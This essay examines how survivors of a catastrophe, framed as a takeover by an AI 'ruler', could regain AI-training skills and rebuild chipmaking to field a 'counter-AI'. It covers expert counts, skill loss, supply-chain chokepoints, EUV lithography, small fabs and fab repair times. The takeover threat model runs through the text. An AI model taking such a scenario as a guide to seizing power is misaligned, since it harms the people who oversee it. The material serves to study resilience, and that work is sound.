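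The trouble cost $69 million, according to GAO: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready. The often-repeated figure of $92 million counts the substitute twice. Neither figure includes the planned cost of the new plant.

Sources disagree about how much of this was due to lost skill. NNSA's reply, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), denies that the agency lost the recipe but admits that retirements made the work harder. The agency had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008. The Center blames poor planning at least as much as missing experts, and NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency simply needed to give the work some priority. The dates partly support both criticisms. Recovery took eight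 years from the decision to refurbish the warhead, but only about two after the plant opened, which is the time NNSA had allowed.

Fogbank is a mild case of lost know-how. A rich country with a pilot plant, old records and several national laboratories needed two years of full-scale work to recover one material that had been out of production for little more than a decade. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now has a division devoted to preserving weapons knowledge and sharing it with newcomers, but most industries have nothing comparable.

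### Who can train a model and who can run a fab

Nobody publishes a count of the people who can train a large AI model, but papers give a sense of how big the teams are. Meta's paper on its OPT-175B model has 19 authors. DeepSeek-V3's report lists about 200 people, including some who are not engineers. If about 40 organisations have trained large general-purpose models, and 50 to 200 people at each have done hands-on work, the total is 2,000 to 8,000. Many more people could learn, since NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, draws more than 15,000 people a year and universities worldwide teach the methods.

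A good programmer can train a small model within weeks, but probably needs a year or two on a real cluster to learn how large runs go wrong. Some of that experience is written down. Meta published the OPT-175B team's logbook, which has more than 100 pages on what broke and what the engineers tried next.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that unwritten know-how spreads easily. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work, yet the company produced a model close to the American ones of the time. But China already had many AI laboratories, and some of DeepSeek's staff had worked abroad, so its success doesn't clearly show that people could learn these skills from papers alone.

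Only three companies, TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, run fabs (chip factories) that make chips at or near the leading edge in large numbers. TSMC alone has more than 80,000 employees, though many of them make older kinds of chip. A reasonable guess is that 20,000 to 50,000 people worldwide have worked on the most advanced processes.

That is more people than can train a large model, but each of them knows a smaller part of the job. An engineer who has spent ten years etching silicon can't take over from one who grows thin films on it. A company may have only a few dozen people who understand a step well, and it keeps the exact settings secret. AI Impacts describes much of the knowledge in the chip supply chain as local, stored in engineers' minds and passed on through apprenticeship. Former employees of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, are valuable to its Chinese competitors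 for this reason.

| | Training a large model | Running a leading fab |
|---|---|---|
| People with direct experience | 2,000 to 8,000 | 20,000 to 50,000, in many specialities |
| Smallest plausible team | 20 to 200 | 2,000 or more, plus suppliers |
| Training with a teacher | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 2 years for routine work, 5 to 10 for a senior engineer |
| Where the knowledge is | Papers, public code, company secrets | Mostly inside a few companies |
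| Time for one experiment | Minutes to months | About 3 months for a complete chip |

TSMC offers the best evidence on training for a fab, though it gives only a rough estimate. The company sent about 600 American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months before it opened its first advanced factory in Arizona. They learned in a working fab from people who already ran one, but survivors might have no working fab and no one with experience to teach them.

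The time each experiment takes may matter more than the number of experts. Suppose people need 100 attempts to rediscover a trick, and each attempt depends on the last. This takes about a month if each attempt is a small training run of seven hours, but 25 years if each is a wafer that takes three months to finish. Real engineers learn much faster than that because they test single steps and run many wafers at once, but they can't eliminate the difference.

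### Skill that fades before any takeover

The number of people who can do this work without AI's help may already be falling. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a new engineer can spend years directing AI and checking its code while writing little themselves.

There is some evidence that using AI weakens skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth of the relevant type in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics adopted it. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

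An experiment on programmers is more relevant to rebuilding AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code. But the experiment covered only one short task, and an engineer who loses fluency in routine code may still understand how a training run works.

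When the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, several senior people left and weapons designers came to rely more on their computer programs. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

A saved AI model could make up for some of the lost expertise. It could explain papers, interpret error messages and set exercises, and it would still be available after human experts retired. It may be a very good teacher of machine learning, because its training text includes a lot of code and discussion of what went wrong in other people's projects. For chipmaking, it could teach the published physics and chemistry but probably not TSMC's settings, which the company has never released. It also couldn't detect a pump's odd vibration without a sensor. Learners would still have to practise on real machines.

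### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Besides losing particular experts, a small population may be unable to maintain complicated skills. The best-known argument for this comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. They numbered about 4,000 in the 18th century, according to a Discover article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012).

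In Henrich's model, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky or have a better idea and surpass it. A larger group has more of these lucky learners. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher and β is how much learners vary. Skill holds steady when Δz is zero, which gives a minimum population of

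N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The minimum is about 1,700 learners for a fairly hard skill with α/β of 8, and about 12,400 for one with α/β of 10. *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, explains that the same process can therefore improve simple skills while complex ones decay. Because Δz depends on the logarithm of N, losing 90% of the learners lowers Δz by 2.3β whether the group began with a thousand people or a million.

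Critics doubt both the model and the history. Vaesen argues in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill is distributed and how selectively people learn. If children mostly learn from their parents instead of seeking out the best teacher, population size matters much less. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on how risky their food supply is than on population size. Tasmanians may have dropped some tools because they no longer needed them. In support of the model, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger Pacific island societies had more kinds of fishing tools, though they compared only ten societies.

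Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his population thresholds don't apply to survivors who have books, videos and a language model. A learner who forgets a step could look it up, which would reduce α, the average loss of skill in copying. These aids would help least with skills that nobody has managed to record.

Division of labour sets a firmer limit. A 99.99% death toll would leave 800,000 survivors, who are generously assumed here to live in one place. If half were fit to work and 80% of those had to grow food, 80,000 would be left for medicine, building, teaching and everything else. TSMC alone employs about that many people, not counting its suppliers. A determined society could spare a team of 100 to train models, which would be about one in 800 of those workers.

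### If 90% or 99% of experts died

Suppose a catastrophe kills people at random, and each field has 20 specialities of equal size, all necessary. The table shows the chance that at least one expert in every speciality survives.

| Experts before | Left if 90% die | All 20 specialities covered | Left if 99% die | All 20 specialities covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 23% | 5 | Impossible with 5 people |
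| 5,000 | 500 | Over 99% | 50 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | Over 99% | 500 | Over 99% |

Perhaps only 500 people understand one difficult part of chipmaking. About 5,000 people have trained large models, and a rough guess puts the number of experts in advanced fabs at up to 50,000. Machine learning would probably still have experts in every speciality after losing 90% of its people. After a 99% loss it would have gaps, but its specialities overlap enough that a good engineer could learn a related job from papers. The larger total for chipmaking is misleading, because a fab needs far more than 20 specialities, and some of them may have only a few hundred experts worldwide. If 99.99% of people died, a field of 50,000 would have about five experts left.

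The survivors would also have to find one another. If n people are scattered at random over an area A, the average distance from one person to the nearest other is about 0.5 × √(A/n). Over the world's land outside Antarctica, that is about 260 kilometres for 500 experts, 820 kilometres for 50 and 2,600 kilometres for five. Without telephones or transport, the five would probably never meet.

Experts in a field tend to live near each other, however. If half of a field of 5,000 lived around one city of eight million, a 99% loss would leave 25 of them among 80,000 people, and they could find each other through a notice board or a local radio station. Author lists in old papers would supply names and employers. But clustering also means that one local disaster could remove most of a field's experts. Much of the world's experience with the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, so a war or an epidemic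 there would do far more damage than random losses would.

Once the surviving experts were together, they would have limited time to pass on their skills. An expert aged 45 might have 25 working years left and need five or ten of them to train a successor. Without a computing cluster or chip fab to practise on, the successor would learn mainly what the expert could put into words.

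## What making new chips requires

Even a well-kept stock of accelerators shrinks every year, so survivors who needed a counter-AI for decades would eventually have to make new chips. A fab builds many copies of a chip at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Each copy has a layer of transistors, the switches that do the computing, under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring. An H100 contains 80 billion transistors.

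### From quartz to an accelerator

Producers heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace to get silicon that is about 99% pure. Wafers need silicon that is 99.9999999% pure, an executive at a materials distributor told Nikkei Asia for a 2022 investigation of chip supply chains. To purify it, a chemical plant turns the silicon into a volatile liquid, distils the liquid repeatedly and recovers solid silicon from the vapour on hot rods. Wafer makers melt the purified silicon in a crucible of very pure quartz, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a single large crystal, which they saw into wafers and polish.

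The circuit pattern comes from a set of masks, quartz plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. A machine draws each pattern with electron beams. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine shines light through a mask. The machine's lenses or mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto one patch of the wafer after another. A chemical then washes away the exposed film. An advanced chip takes 100 or more rounds of this, according to Brainport Eindhoven, and fabs use their newest machines only for the layers with the smallest features.

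Other machines work on the wafer between exposures. Etchers use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut away whatever the photoresist leaves uncovered. Deposition machines add thin films of metal or insulator, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. An implanter fires atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon to control how it conducts, which is called doping, and a furnace then repairs the damage this does to the crystal. At the end, a tester touches each chip with fine needles to find the ones that work.

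An accelerator also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. Packaging plants mount several stacks beside the processor on a slab with very fine wiring, then attach the assembly to a base that connects it to the circuit board. Memory and processors come from separate fabs because each memory cell needs a tiny capacitor to hold its charge. Three companies dominate the memory market (Hofer 2026, *YouTuber builds RAM in his garden shed*). They are also adopting the newest lithography machines (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*), so HBM is no easier to replace than the processor.

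| Step | Scarce machine or material | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure silicon | Chip-grade silicon | A handful, including Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (US) and Tokuyama (Japan) |
| Wafers | Quartz for crucibles | Mostly two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Wafers | 300 mm wafers | Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea |
| Masks | Electron-beam writers for the finest masks | IMS (Austria) and NuFlare (Japan) |
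| Lithography | Photoresist | Mostly Japanese companies |
| Lithography | Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Lithography | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | ASML only |
| Etching and deposition | Plasma etchers and film-growing machines | Mainly Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) and Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Doping | Ion implanters | Mainly Applied Materials and Axcelis (US) |
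| Testing | Automatic testers | Mainly Advantest (Japan) and Teradyne (US) |
| Memory | HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Packaging | Insulating film for the base | Almost entirely Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company |

### The suppliers behind the suppliers

These companies have few suppliers of their own. Fabs carry corrosive chemicals and ultrapure water through pipes, valves and pumps made of plastics called fluoropolymers. Only Chemours in the United States and Daikin in Japan supply one of these plastics, PFA, and China mines nearly 60% of the fluorspar used to make fluoropolymers. Rotarex of Luxembourg holds close to 80% of the market for valves on cylinders of ultrapure gas. In 2022, shortages of such parts held up machines that cost millions of dollars. One TSMC supplier told Nikkei Asia that it had opened a box from a 100-piece order and found ten pieces.

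Boston Consulting Group counted at least 50 chokepoints in the chip industry, which it defined as items for which one country or region has 65% or more of the supply. The count doesn't measure how hard those suppliers would be to replace. Executives said a newcomer would need 10 to 20 years to qualify as a maker of gas-cylinder valves, but they meant the time needed to satisfy many governments' safety authorities. Survivors could skip most of that process if they accepted the risk of leaks.

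Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, told an industry forum in 2021 that anyone trying to re-establish a complete chip supply chain in the United States would "not find it as a possible task". He said that even after spending hundreds of billions of dollars, the chain would be incomplete and its chips would cost much more. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the broader claim that no country or even continent can be entirely self-sufficient.

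Chang's company benefits when governments decide not to build rivals, but China's experience supported him at the time. China set up enormous state funds for the industry, yet its chip production rose only from 12.7% to 16.7% of its needs over the decade to 2021. But Chang and von der Leyen both had in mind a modern industry that could sell its products. A group that wanted a few thousand older chips, at any price, would need far fewer suppliers.

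### How an EUV machine works

Lithography sets the size of the smallest features on a chip. A standard formula for the finest detail that a lens can print is

smallest feature ≈ 0.61 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raises NA to 1.35. The formula gives 87 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with an NA of 0.33 the limit is 25 nm. Fabs get down to about half of these values by adjusting the masks and the angle of the light.

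No lamp or laser produces EUV light directly. ASML says its machines make it from tin. A generator shoots molten droplets across a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, which emits EUV light. The plasma is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the latest machines repeat the process 60,000 times a second.

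Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, and technicians polish it until the bumps are less than an atom high. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest mountain would be a millimetre high, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The newsletter writer Winston counts about eleven reflections between the source and the wafer, and each mirror reflects at most 70% of the light. At most about 2% (0.7¹¹) therefore reaches the wafer, or 5 watts from a 250-watt source. The machine must also line up each layer of the chip with the ones below. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* puts the alignment error between two of the latest machines at about 0.9 nm, roughly the width of four silicon atoms.

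Even knowing this principle, ASML took a long time to develop a working product. A Dutch professor projected the country's first EUV images in 1990, and ASML started its own programme in 1997, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. The light source in its first prototype, from 2010, produced one watt. ASML reached 250 watts, enough to print 125 wafers an hour, only in 2018. It got there partly by flattening the droplets before the main pulse and by stopping light from the plasma from disturbing the laser. Survivors would know about both advances, which could save them years of false starts, but they would still have to build the machine.

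A complete EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts. More than 35,000 of these are in the optics, which weigh 3.5 tonnes and are made by the German company Zeiss, according to the research firm TrendForce. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies the laser. ASML says it buys about 80% of its materials from other companies, and its *Annual Report 2025* reports 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. Those totals include work on DUV machines, so EUV machines alone depend on fewer. But even with all those people and suppliers, ASML delivered only 48 EUV systems in 2025.

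The optics are probably the hardest part to copy. Zeiss and ASML had worked together for nearly 30 years by 2022, and several executives told Nikkei Asia that a new optical partner would need five to ten years of joint development before the first results. A surviving EUV machine would be very valuable, but it would need constant attention. ASML keeps engineers at its customers' fabs day and night, and passes the problems they can't solve to specialists in particular modules.

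Another kind of short-wavelength machine might be easier to build. Substrate, an American start-up, is developing X-ray lithography and has released impressive measurements. The company promises wafers at half the present cost, but SemiAnalysis is waiting to see whether it delivers. The design uses a particle accelerator as its light source, so it would be poorly suited to a small workshop.

### Why fabs are so large and so easily upset

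*Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, examines the economics of fabs to judge whether governments could slow the growth of computing power by regulating them. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries put the cost of a 7 nm fab at $10–12 billion and a 5 nm fab at $14–18 billion. From 1998 to 2010 the cost doubled about every seven years, much slower than the three or four years in the industry's rule of thumb, but still fast enough to drive most companies out. Gwern cites a count of 20 manufacturers that could make chips at 130 nm and only five at 22 or 20 nm.

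These lengths are names for generations of chipmaking, called nodes. They stopped matching any real measurement in the late 1990s. For example, a 28 nm chip has wires about 45 nm wide.

A fab's physical scale is easier to relate to survivors' situation than its price. According to Gwern, a large fab can have 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water and draw 55 to 65 megawatts. Intel expected its Fab 42 in Arizona to take 45,000 tons of steel and 10.5 million hours of construction work, enough to occupy 5,000 people for a year.

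Gwern argues that this concentration is a basic feature of the industry. Fixed costs are so high that only enormous output can cover them, and manufacturers also learn by producing. For example, engineers at Princeton choosing vacuum tubes for one of the first computers found that a cheap mass-produced type was more reliable than expensive tubes sold for their long life. Gwern expects that if every fab disappeared while research continued, people could make chips only by hand, in small quantities.

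The part of this argument about cost matters less after a takeover. A company has to match its competitors' prices, but survivors could pay a thousand times as much per chip if they had the labour. Learning matters more, because a fab that makes few wafers has few chances to find out what is ruining them. The usual estimate of yield, the fraction of chips that work, is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A good fab might have 0.1 defects per square centimetre. An H100 covers 8.1 square centimetres, so 44% of them would work before any repair. In a beginner's fab with one defect per square centimetre, only three in 10,000 would. The same beginner would get 37% of chips that covered one square centimetre, so survivors should start with small chips.

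Fabs are also easy to disrupt by accident. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba memory plant in Japan ruined so many wafers that the company expected to lose up to a fifth of its shipments for two months. A fab on a patched-up grid would need its own steady power supply, with large batteries or flywheels to cover the gaps.

### What people have made in garages, sheds and universities

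People have made simple chips with very little equipment. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, then in high school, used lithography to make an integrated circuit in his parents' garage, the first known to be made this way at home. It was an amplifier with six transistors. The process used four masks and had 66 steps, which took about twelve hours, according to Hackaday's *More Details on That First Home Made Lithographically Produced IC* (2018).

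His next chip had 100 transistors with features of 10 micrometres (µm), or 10,000 nm, made by the same basic process as Intel's first processor of 1971. Zeloof reports in *Second IC :)* that the transistors worked very well, although he had impure chemicals and no cleanroom. Of 15 chips, at least one worked completely and at least two more had about 80% of their transistors working. This is good evidence that chips with large features tolerate dirt, but weaker evidence that survivors could start from nothing, because Zeloof bought wafers that a factory had already coated with the two most delicate layers. He also found no photoresist supplier that would deliver to a private house, and his attempt to make his own was unfinished when he wrote about it.

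Students at Carnegie Mellon University turned the idea into a shared project, Hacker Fab. They spent $100,000 and two years getting their first working chips, according to Hacker Fab (2024), and want to publish plans for a fab that costs under $10,000 and makes chips with 1,000 transistors. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's $3,000 lithography machine. A video projector shines the pattern through a microscope lens, so the machine needs no masks. With 410 nm light and an NA of 0.25, the lens formula gives a limit of 1 µm, but the machine achieves 2 µm. The students have used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with a 5 µm gate (the part that switches the current). Groups at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the University of California, Irvine, have built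 copies.

The machine prints a patch of about 0.6 square millimetres in eight seconds. At that rate, one layer on a 300 mm wafer would take 11 days, not counting the time to move between patches. ASML's best-selling EUV machine prints 230 wafers an hour. The students' machine contains a digital camera, a microcontroller and a Texas Instruments mirror chip with millions of moving parts, and it needs a computer to run. The projector it uses has often been out of stock. Survivors could salvage these parts from offices and cinemas for decades, but they couldn't make new ones with the machine.

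Memory is at an even earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom* describes working memory cells that a YouTuber called Dr. Semiconductor made in his shed in 2026. The array had 20 cells, according to SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home*. By comparison, an H100's memory holds 640 billion bits.

Small commercial fabs would be more useful to survivors, if enough of them existed. TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done* reports that InchFab, an American company, offers fabs about the size of shipping containers for $5 million to $15 million. Zeloof now runs Fab2 with the chip designer Jim Keller. The company builds all its own tools, including the pumps and valves, and wants to mass-produce whole fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. Such fabs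 would address the supplier problem better than anything else in this field. Fab2 draws patterns with an electron beam, which can print very fine features but may take longer to pattern one small chip than an EUV machine takes to pattern a whole wafer.

Fab2's progress is unclear. The company says it has a large building in Austin and a factory in nearby Lockhart, but local officials knew of neither, according to 蕃新聞's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026). State records show only a warehouse conversion of about 13,500 square feet.

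### Four generations of chipmaking

The chip factories of the past 40 years fall between a garage and a modern fab. The staff numbers below are rough guesses for a small fab and exclude the people who make its tools and materials.

| Process | First used in volume | Lithography | Masks per chip | Staff | What it can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | Late 1980s | Mercury lamp | 10–15 | 100–300 | Intel 80486 processor, 1.2 million transistors |
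| 90 nm | About 2004 | DUV, dry | About 30 | 500–1,000 | Graphics chip of 2006, 680 million transistors |
| 28 nm | About 2011 | DUV through water | 40–50 | 1,000–2,000 | Google's first AI chip |
| 7 nm | 2018 | DUV with repeated exposures, or EUV | About 80 | 2,000 or more | Nvidia A100, 54 billion transistors |

Each step down the table adds new kinds of equipment. A 1 µm fab needs furnaces, an implanter and simple plasma etchers, and it makes the chips' wires from aluminium. A 90 nm fab also needs copper plating and machines that polish each layer flat. At 28 nm, the fab insulates each transistor's gate with a film of hafnium oxide, deposited one atomic layer at a time. At 7 nm, the transistors stand up from the surface as narrow fins.

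Fabs can make 7 nm chips without EUV. TSMC made its first ones, including the A100, with DUV alone, although Nikkei Asia calls EUV indispensable for chips of 7 nm and below. With DUV, the fab splits a dense layer's pattern across several masks and exposes the wafer once for each, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Chinese fabs have used this method because export controls bar them from buying EUV machines.

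### How many old chips equal one H100

The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 700 watts. Chips actually made with older manufacturing processes give a fair idea of what those processes can do, but most were graphics cards or general-purpose processors, which use much of their area for functions that AI does not need.

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm chip from 2015, shows how much a specialised design helps. It performs 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and uses at most 75 watts. An H100, which is about seven years newer, performs about 2,000 trillion, so it would take 22 of the TPUs to match it. Together they would use up to 1.65 kilowatts, 2.4 times as much as the H100.

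That TPU could only run finished models, because training needs numbers with a wider range. Suppose a 28 nm training chip of the same size reached a quarter of the speed and used twice the power. It would perform 2.3 × 10¹³ operations a second on 150 watts. Both assumptions are fairly cautious guesses. The table compares this hypothetical chip with real ones.

| Chip | Process | Operations per second | Power | Number equal to one H100 | Power of that many |
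|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 400 W | 3.2 | 1.3 kW |
| Imaginary training chip | 28 nm | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 150 W | 43 | 6.5 kW |
| Nvidia Tesla M40 (2015) | 28 nm | 7 × 10¹² | 250 W | 143 | 36 kW |
| Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 90 nm | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 155 W | 2,900 | 450 kW |
| Intel Pentium Pro (1995) | 350 nm | 2 × 10⁸ | 35 W | 5 million | 175 MW |

The H100 does nine times as much work per watt as the imaginary 28 nm chip and 250,000 times as much as the Pentium Pro. This comparison somewhat understates the older products, because they calculate with more digits than AI training requires. Specialised chips would narrow the gap at every node. In the early 1990s the American company Adaptive Solutions sold a neural-network chip, made on a 0.8 µm process, that performed about 3.2 billion 8-bit operations a second. Matching an H100 on 8-bit work would take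 600,000 of these chips, which is still far too many to be practical.

To replace a cluster of 1,000 H100s, survivors would need 43,000 of the 28 nm training chips. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 180 chips of 3.3 square centimetres. At a mediocre defect rate of 0.5 per square centimetre, 19% of the chips would work, or about 35 per wafer, so the cluster would require about 1,230 wafers. A pilot line that finished 1,000 wafers a month, tiny by commercial standards, could make them in five or six weeks. The cluster would draw about 13 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which a medium-sized hydro plant can provide.

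The cluster of 28 nm chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about three months if it reached the same utilisation as the H100s. Survivors who got a 28 nm fab working could therefore build a serious counter-AI without leading-edge chips. Matching that cluster with Pentium Pros would take five billion chips and 175 gigawatts, more than twice Germany's peak electricity demand.

### Memory and connections

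Raw speed flatters the old chips, because a processor can only work on data that reaches it. To write one token for one user, a model has to read all its active weights from memory:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of active weights

An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 gigabytes of weights for each token, at one byte per weight, so that bandwidth allows at most 90 tokens a second. Google's first TPU reads only 34 gigabytes a second from its external memory, which allows less than one token a second. Matching an H100 would take 22 of those TPUs for arithmetic speed but 99 for memory bandwidth. Serving many users at once eases the problem because one reading of the weights can serve all of them.

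AI chips usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but survivors might manage without it. A module of ordinary computer memory from around 2020 transfers about 25 gigabytes a second. Three modules on each of the 43 training chips would together transfer about 3,200 gigabytes a second, nearly as much as an H100's memory. The full cluster would need 129,000 modules, which survivors could collect from old computers in one large city. They wouldn't have to build a memory fab until those modules ran out.

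Connections between chips are a harder limit, because 43,000 slow chips exchange far more messages during training than 1,000 fast ones. Larger clusters also fail more often. At the failure rate per chip that Salpekar and colleagues expect in very large clusters, the 28 nm cluster would stop every 42 minutes, which good software can handle. A cluster of 2.9 million 90 nm graphics chips would stop every 37 seconds, too often to complete a ten-minute restart. A specialised 90 nm design might cut the number of chips to around 700,000, but the cluster would still stop every two or three minutes.

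Larger chips need fewer connections. The American company Cerebras leaves almost the whole wafer in one piece, and its second design has 850,000 processor cores and 40 gigabytes of memory on 46,225 square millimetres of silicon, according to the magazine Silicon Chip. Such a chip has to be designed to work despite defects, which would suit a fab with poor yields. At 28 nm the same area might hold 8 to 10 gigabytes, enough for a small language model. But powering and cooling a single piece of silicon that uses many kilowatts is difficult, and few engineers have done it.

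Running a small model requires much less powerful hardware. Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it would fit on eight of the 90 nm graphics cards and could generate perhaps ten tokens a second. A single Pentium Pro, given enough memory, would take 80 seconds per token.

### Starting old or starting new

For survivors with some industry left, 28 nm looks like the best target. It is the oldest process considered here whose chips could train a useful model. It doesn't need EUV, most layers need only one exposure, and more of the world's fabs can make 28 nm chips than 7 nm chips. Moving to 7 nm would cut the electricity needed for a given amount of computing to about a fifth, but it would roughly double the number of masks, and every extra layer adds to the risk of ruining the wafer. 7 nm makes sense only for a group that already has a working 7 nm fab or is very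 short of electricity.

A 90 nm fab is a reasonable second choice. It could keep small models running indefinitely, and its lithography machines are simpler and easier to repair. But its chips couldn't support a counter-AI able to challenge a ruler with modern chips.

Survivors with no working fab would probably have to begin at the micrometre scale, even though chips made at that scale are useless for AI. A fab's own machines contain thousands of controllers and sensors that wear out, and a 1 µm process can make replacements for many of them. The work would be slow. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News recall that Intel's 1 µm process took about four weeks per batch and for a long time yielded around one working chip per wafer.

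## How long chipmaking takes to rebuild from partial ruins

Nobody has had to rebuild a ruined chip industry, so estimates of how long it would take have to come from milder cases. The most useful are repairs to damaged fabs, new fabs in places with few experienced workers, and China's attempt to build lithography machines that it isn't allowed to buy.

### Repairing a damaged fab

The best-documented repairs were at the Naka plant of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, about 70 miles northeast of Tokyo. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's electricity and gas and threw around clean-room equipment, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011). Trains had stopped and petrol was unavailable, so even delivering a replacement machine was hard. ElectroIQ (2011) reports that early messages from the site raised doubts about whether Renesas could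 save the plant.

Renesas recovered much faster than it first expected. In late March it hoped to restart some production in July, but it began test production in late April and mass production on 1 and 6 June, about 12 weeks after the earthquake. In The Truth About Cars' *An Unsung Hero Recalls How A Worldwide Crisis Was Averted* (2013), a retired participant said full production returned in August, six months ahead of the original estimate. At the start of that month, ElectroIQ expected it in September.

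A great deal of outside help made this possible. Renesas (2011) reported more than 2,000 support workers from other companies. According to The Detroit Bureau, as many as 2,500 people worked at once in a plant that normally employed several hundred, and about 80,000 people took part worldwide. Competitors also helped, partly because carmakers couldn't finish cars without Renesas's chips and so had less use for other suppliers' chips.

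Ten years later, a much smaller accident stopped Naka's main production line for a month. On 19 March 2021, a copper-plating machine on the lower floor caught fire. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reports that the fire burned 600 square metres, about 5% of that floor's clean room, and 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building. It also damaged the air conditioning and the supply of pure water. The undamaged upper floor had to stop too, because each wafer passes through machines on both floors.

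Workers cleaned every surface of the clean room and replaced the ceiling filters, with help from up to 1,600 people a day from other companies, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). Production restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of its former level. By then Renesas had counted 23 affected machines, and its *UPDATE 6* (2021) reports that suppliers could replace 17 of them by the end of April, during a worldwide chip shortage. The last machine it needed, a polishing machine, arrived on 27 May. Full production returned on 24 June, 14 weeks after the fire, and Renesas expected shipments to catch up in July, according to its *UPDATE 10* (2021).

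Fabs take days to recover from earthquakes that do little damage. After an earthquake struck off Fukushima in March 2022, Renesas's Naka fab restarted its test lines the next day and expected full production within about a week, according to Evertiq's *Renesas looks to return to normal following earthquake*. Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, on 3 April 2024, was centred on the east coast, across the mountains from most of the island's fabs. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within 10 hours, and all its fabs had recovered by the end of the third day. It lost some unfinished wafers but none of its EUV machines.

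| Event | Main damage | Production restarts | Full production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naka earthquake, 2011 | Power and gas cut, equipment thrown about | 12 weeks | 5–7 months |
| Naka fire, 2021 | 23 machines, air and water systems | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Naka earthquake, 2022 | Slight | 1 day, test lines only | About a week (forecast) |
| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | A few machines, unfinished wafers | Hours | 3 days |

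These cases make repair look easier than it would be for survivors, who couldn't order a polishing machine and receive it within ten weeks. They would probably also have fewer workers. If 2,500 people needed 12 weeks to restart Naka in 2011, 250 people would need more than two years to do the same amount of work.

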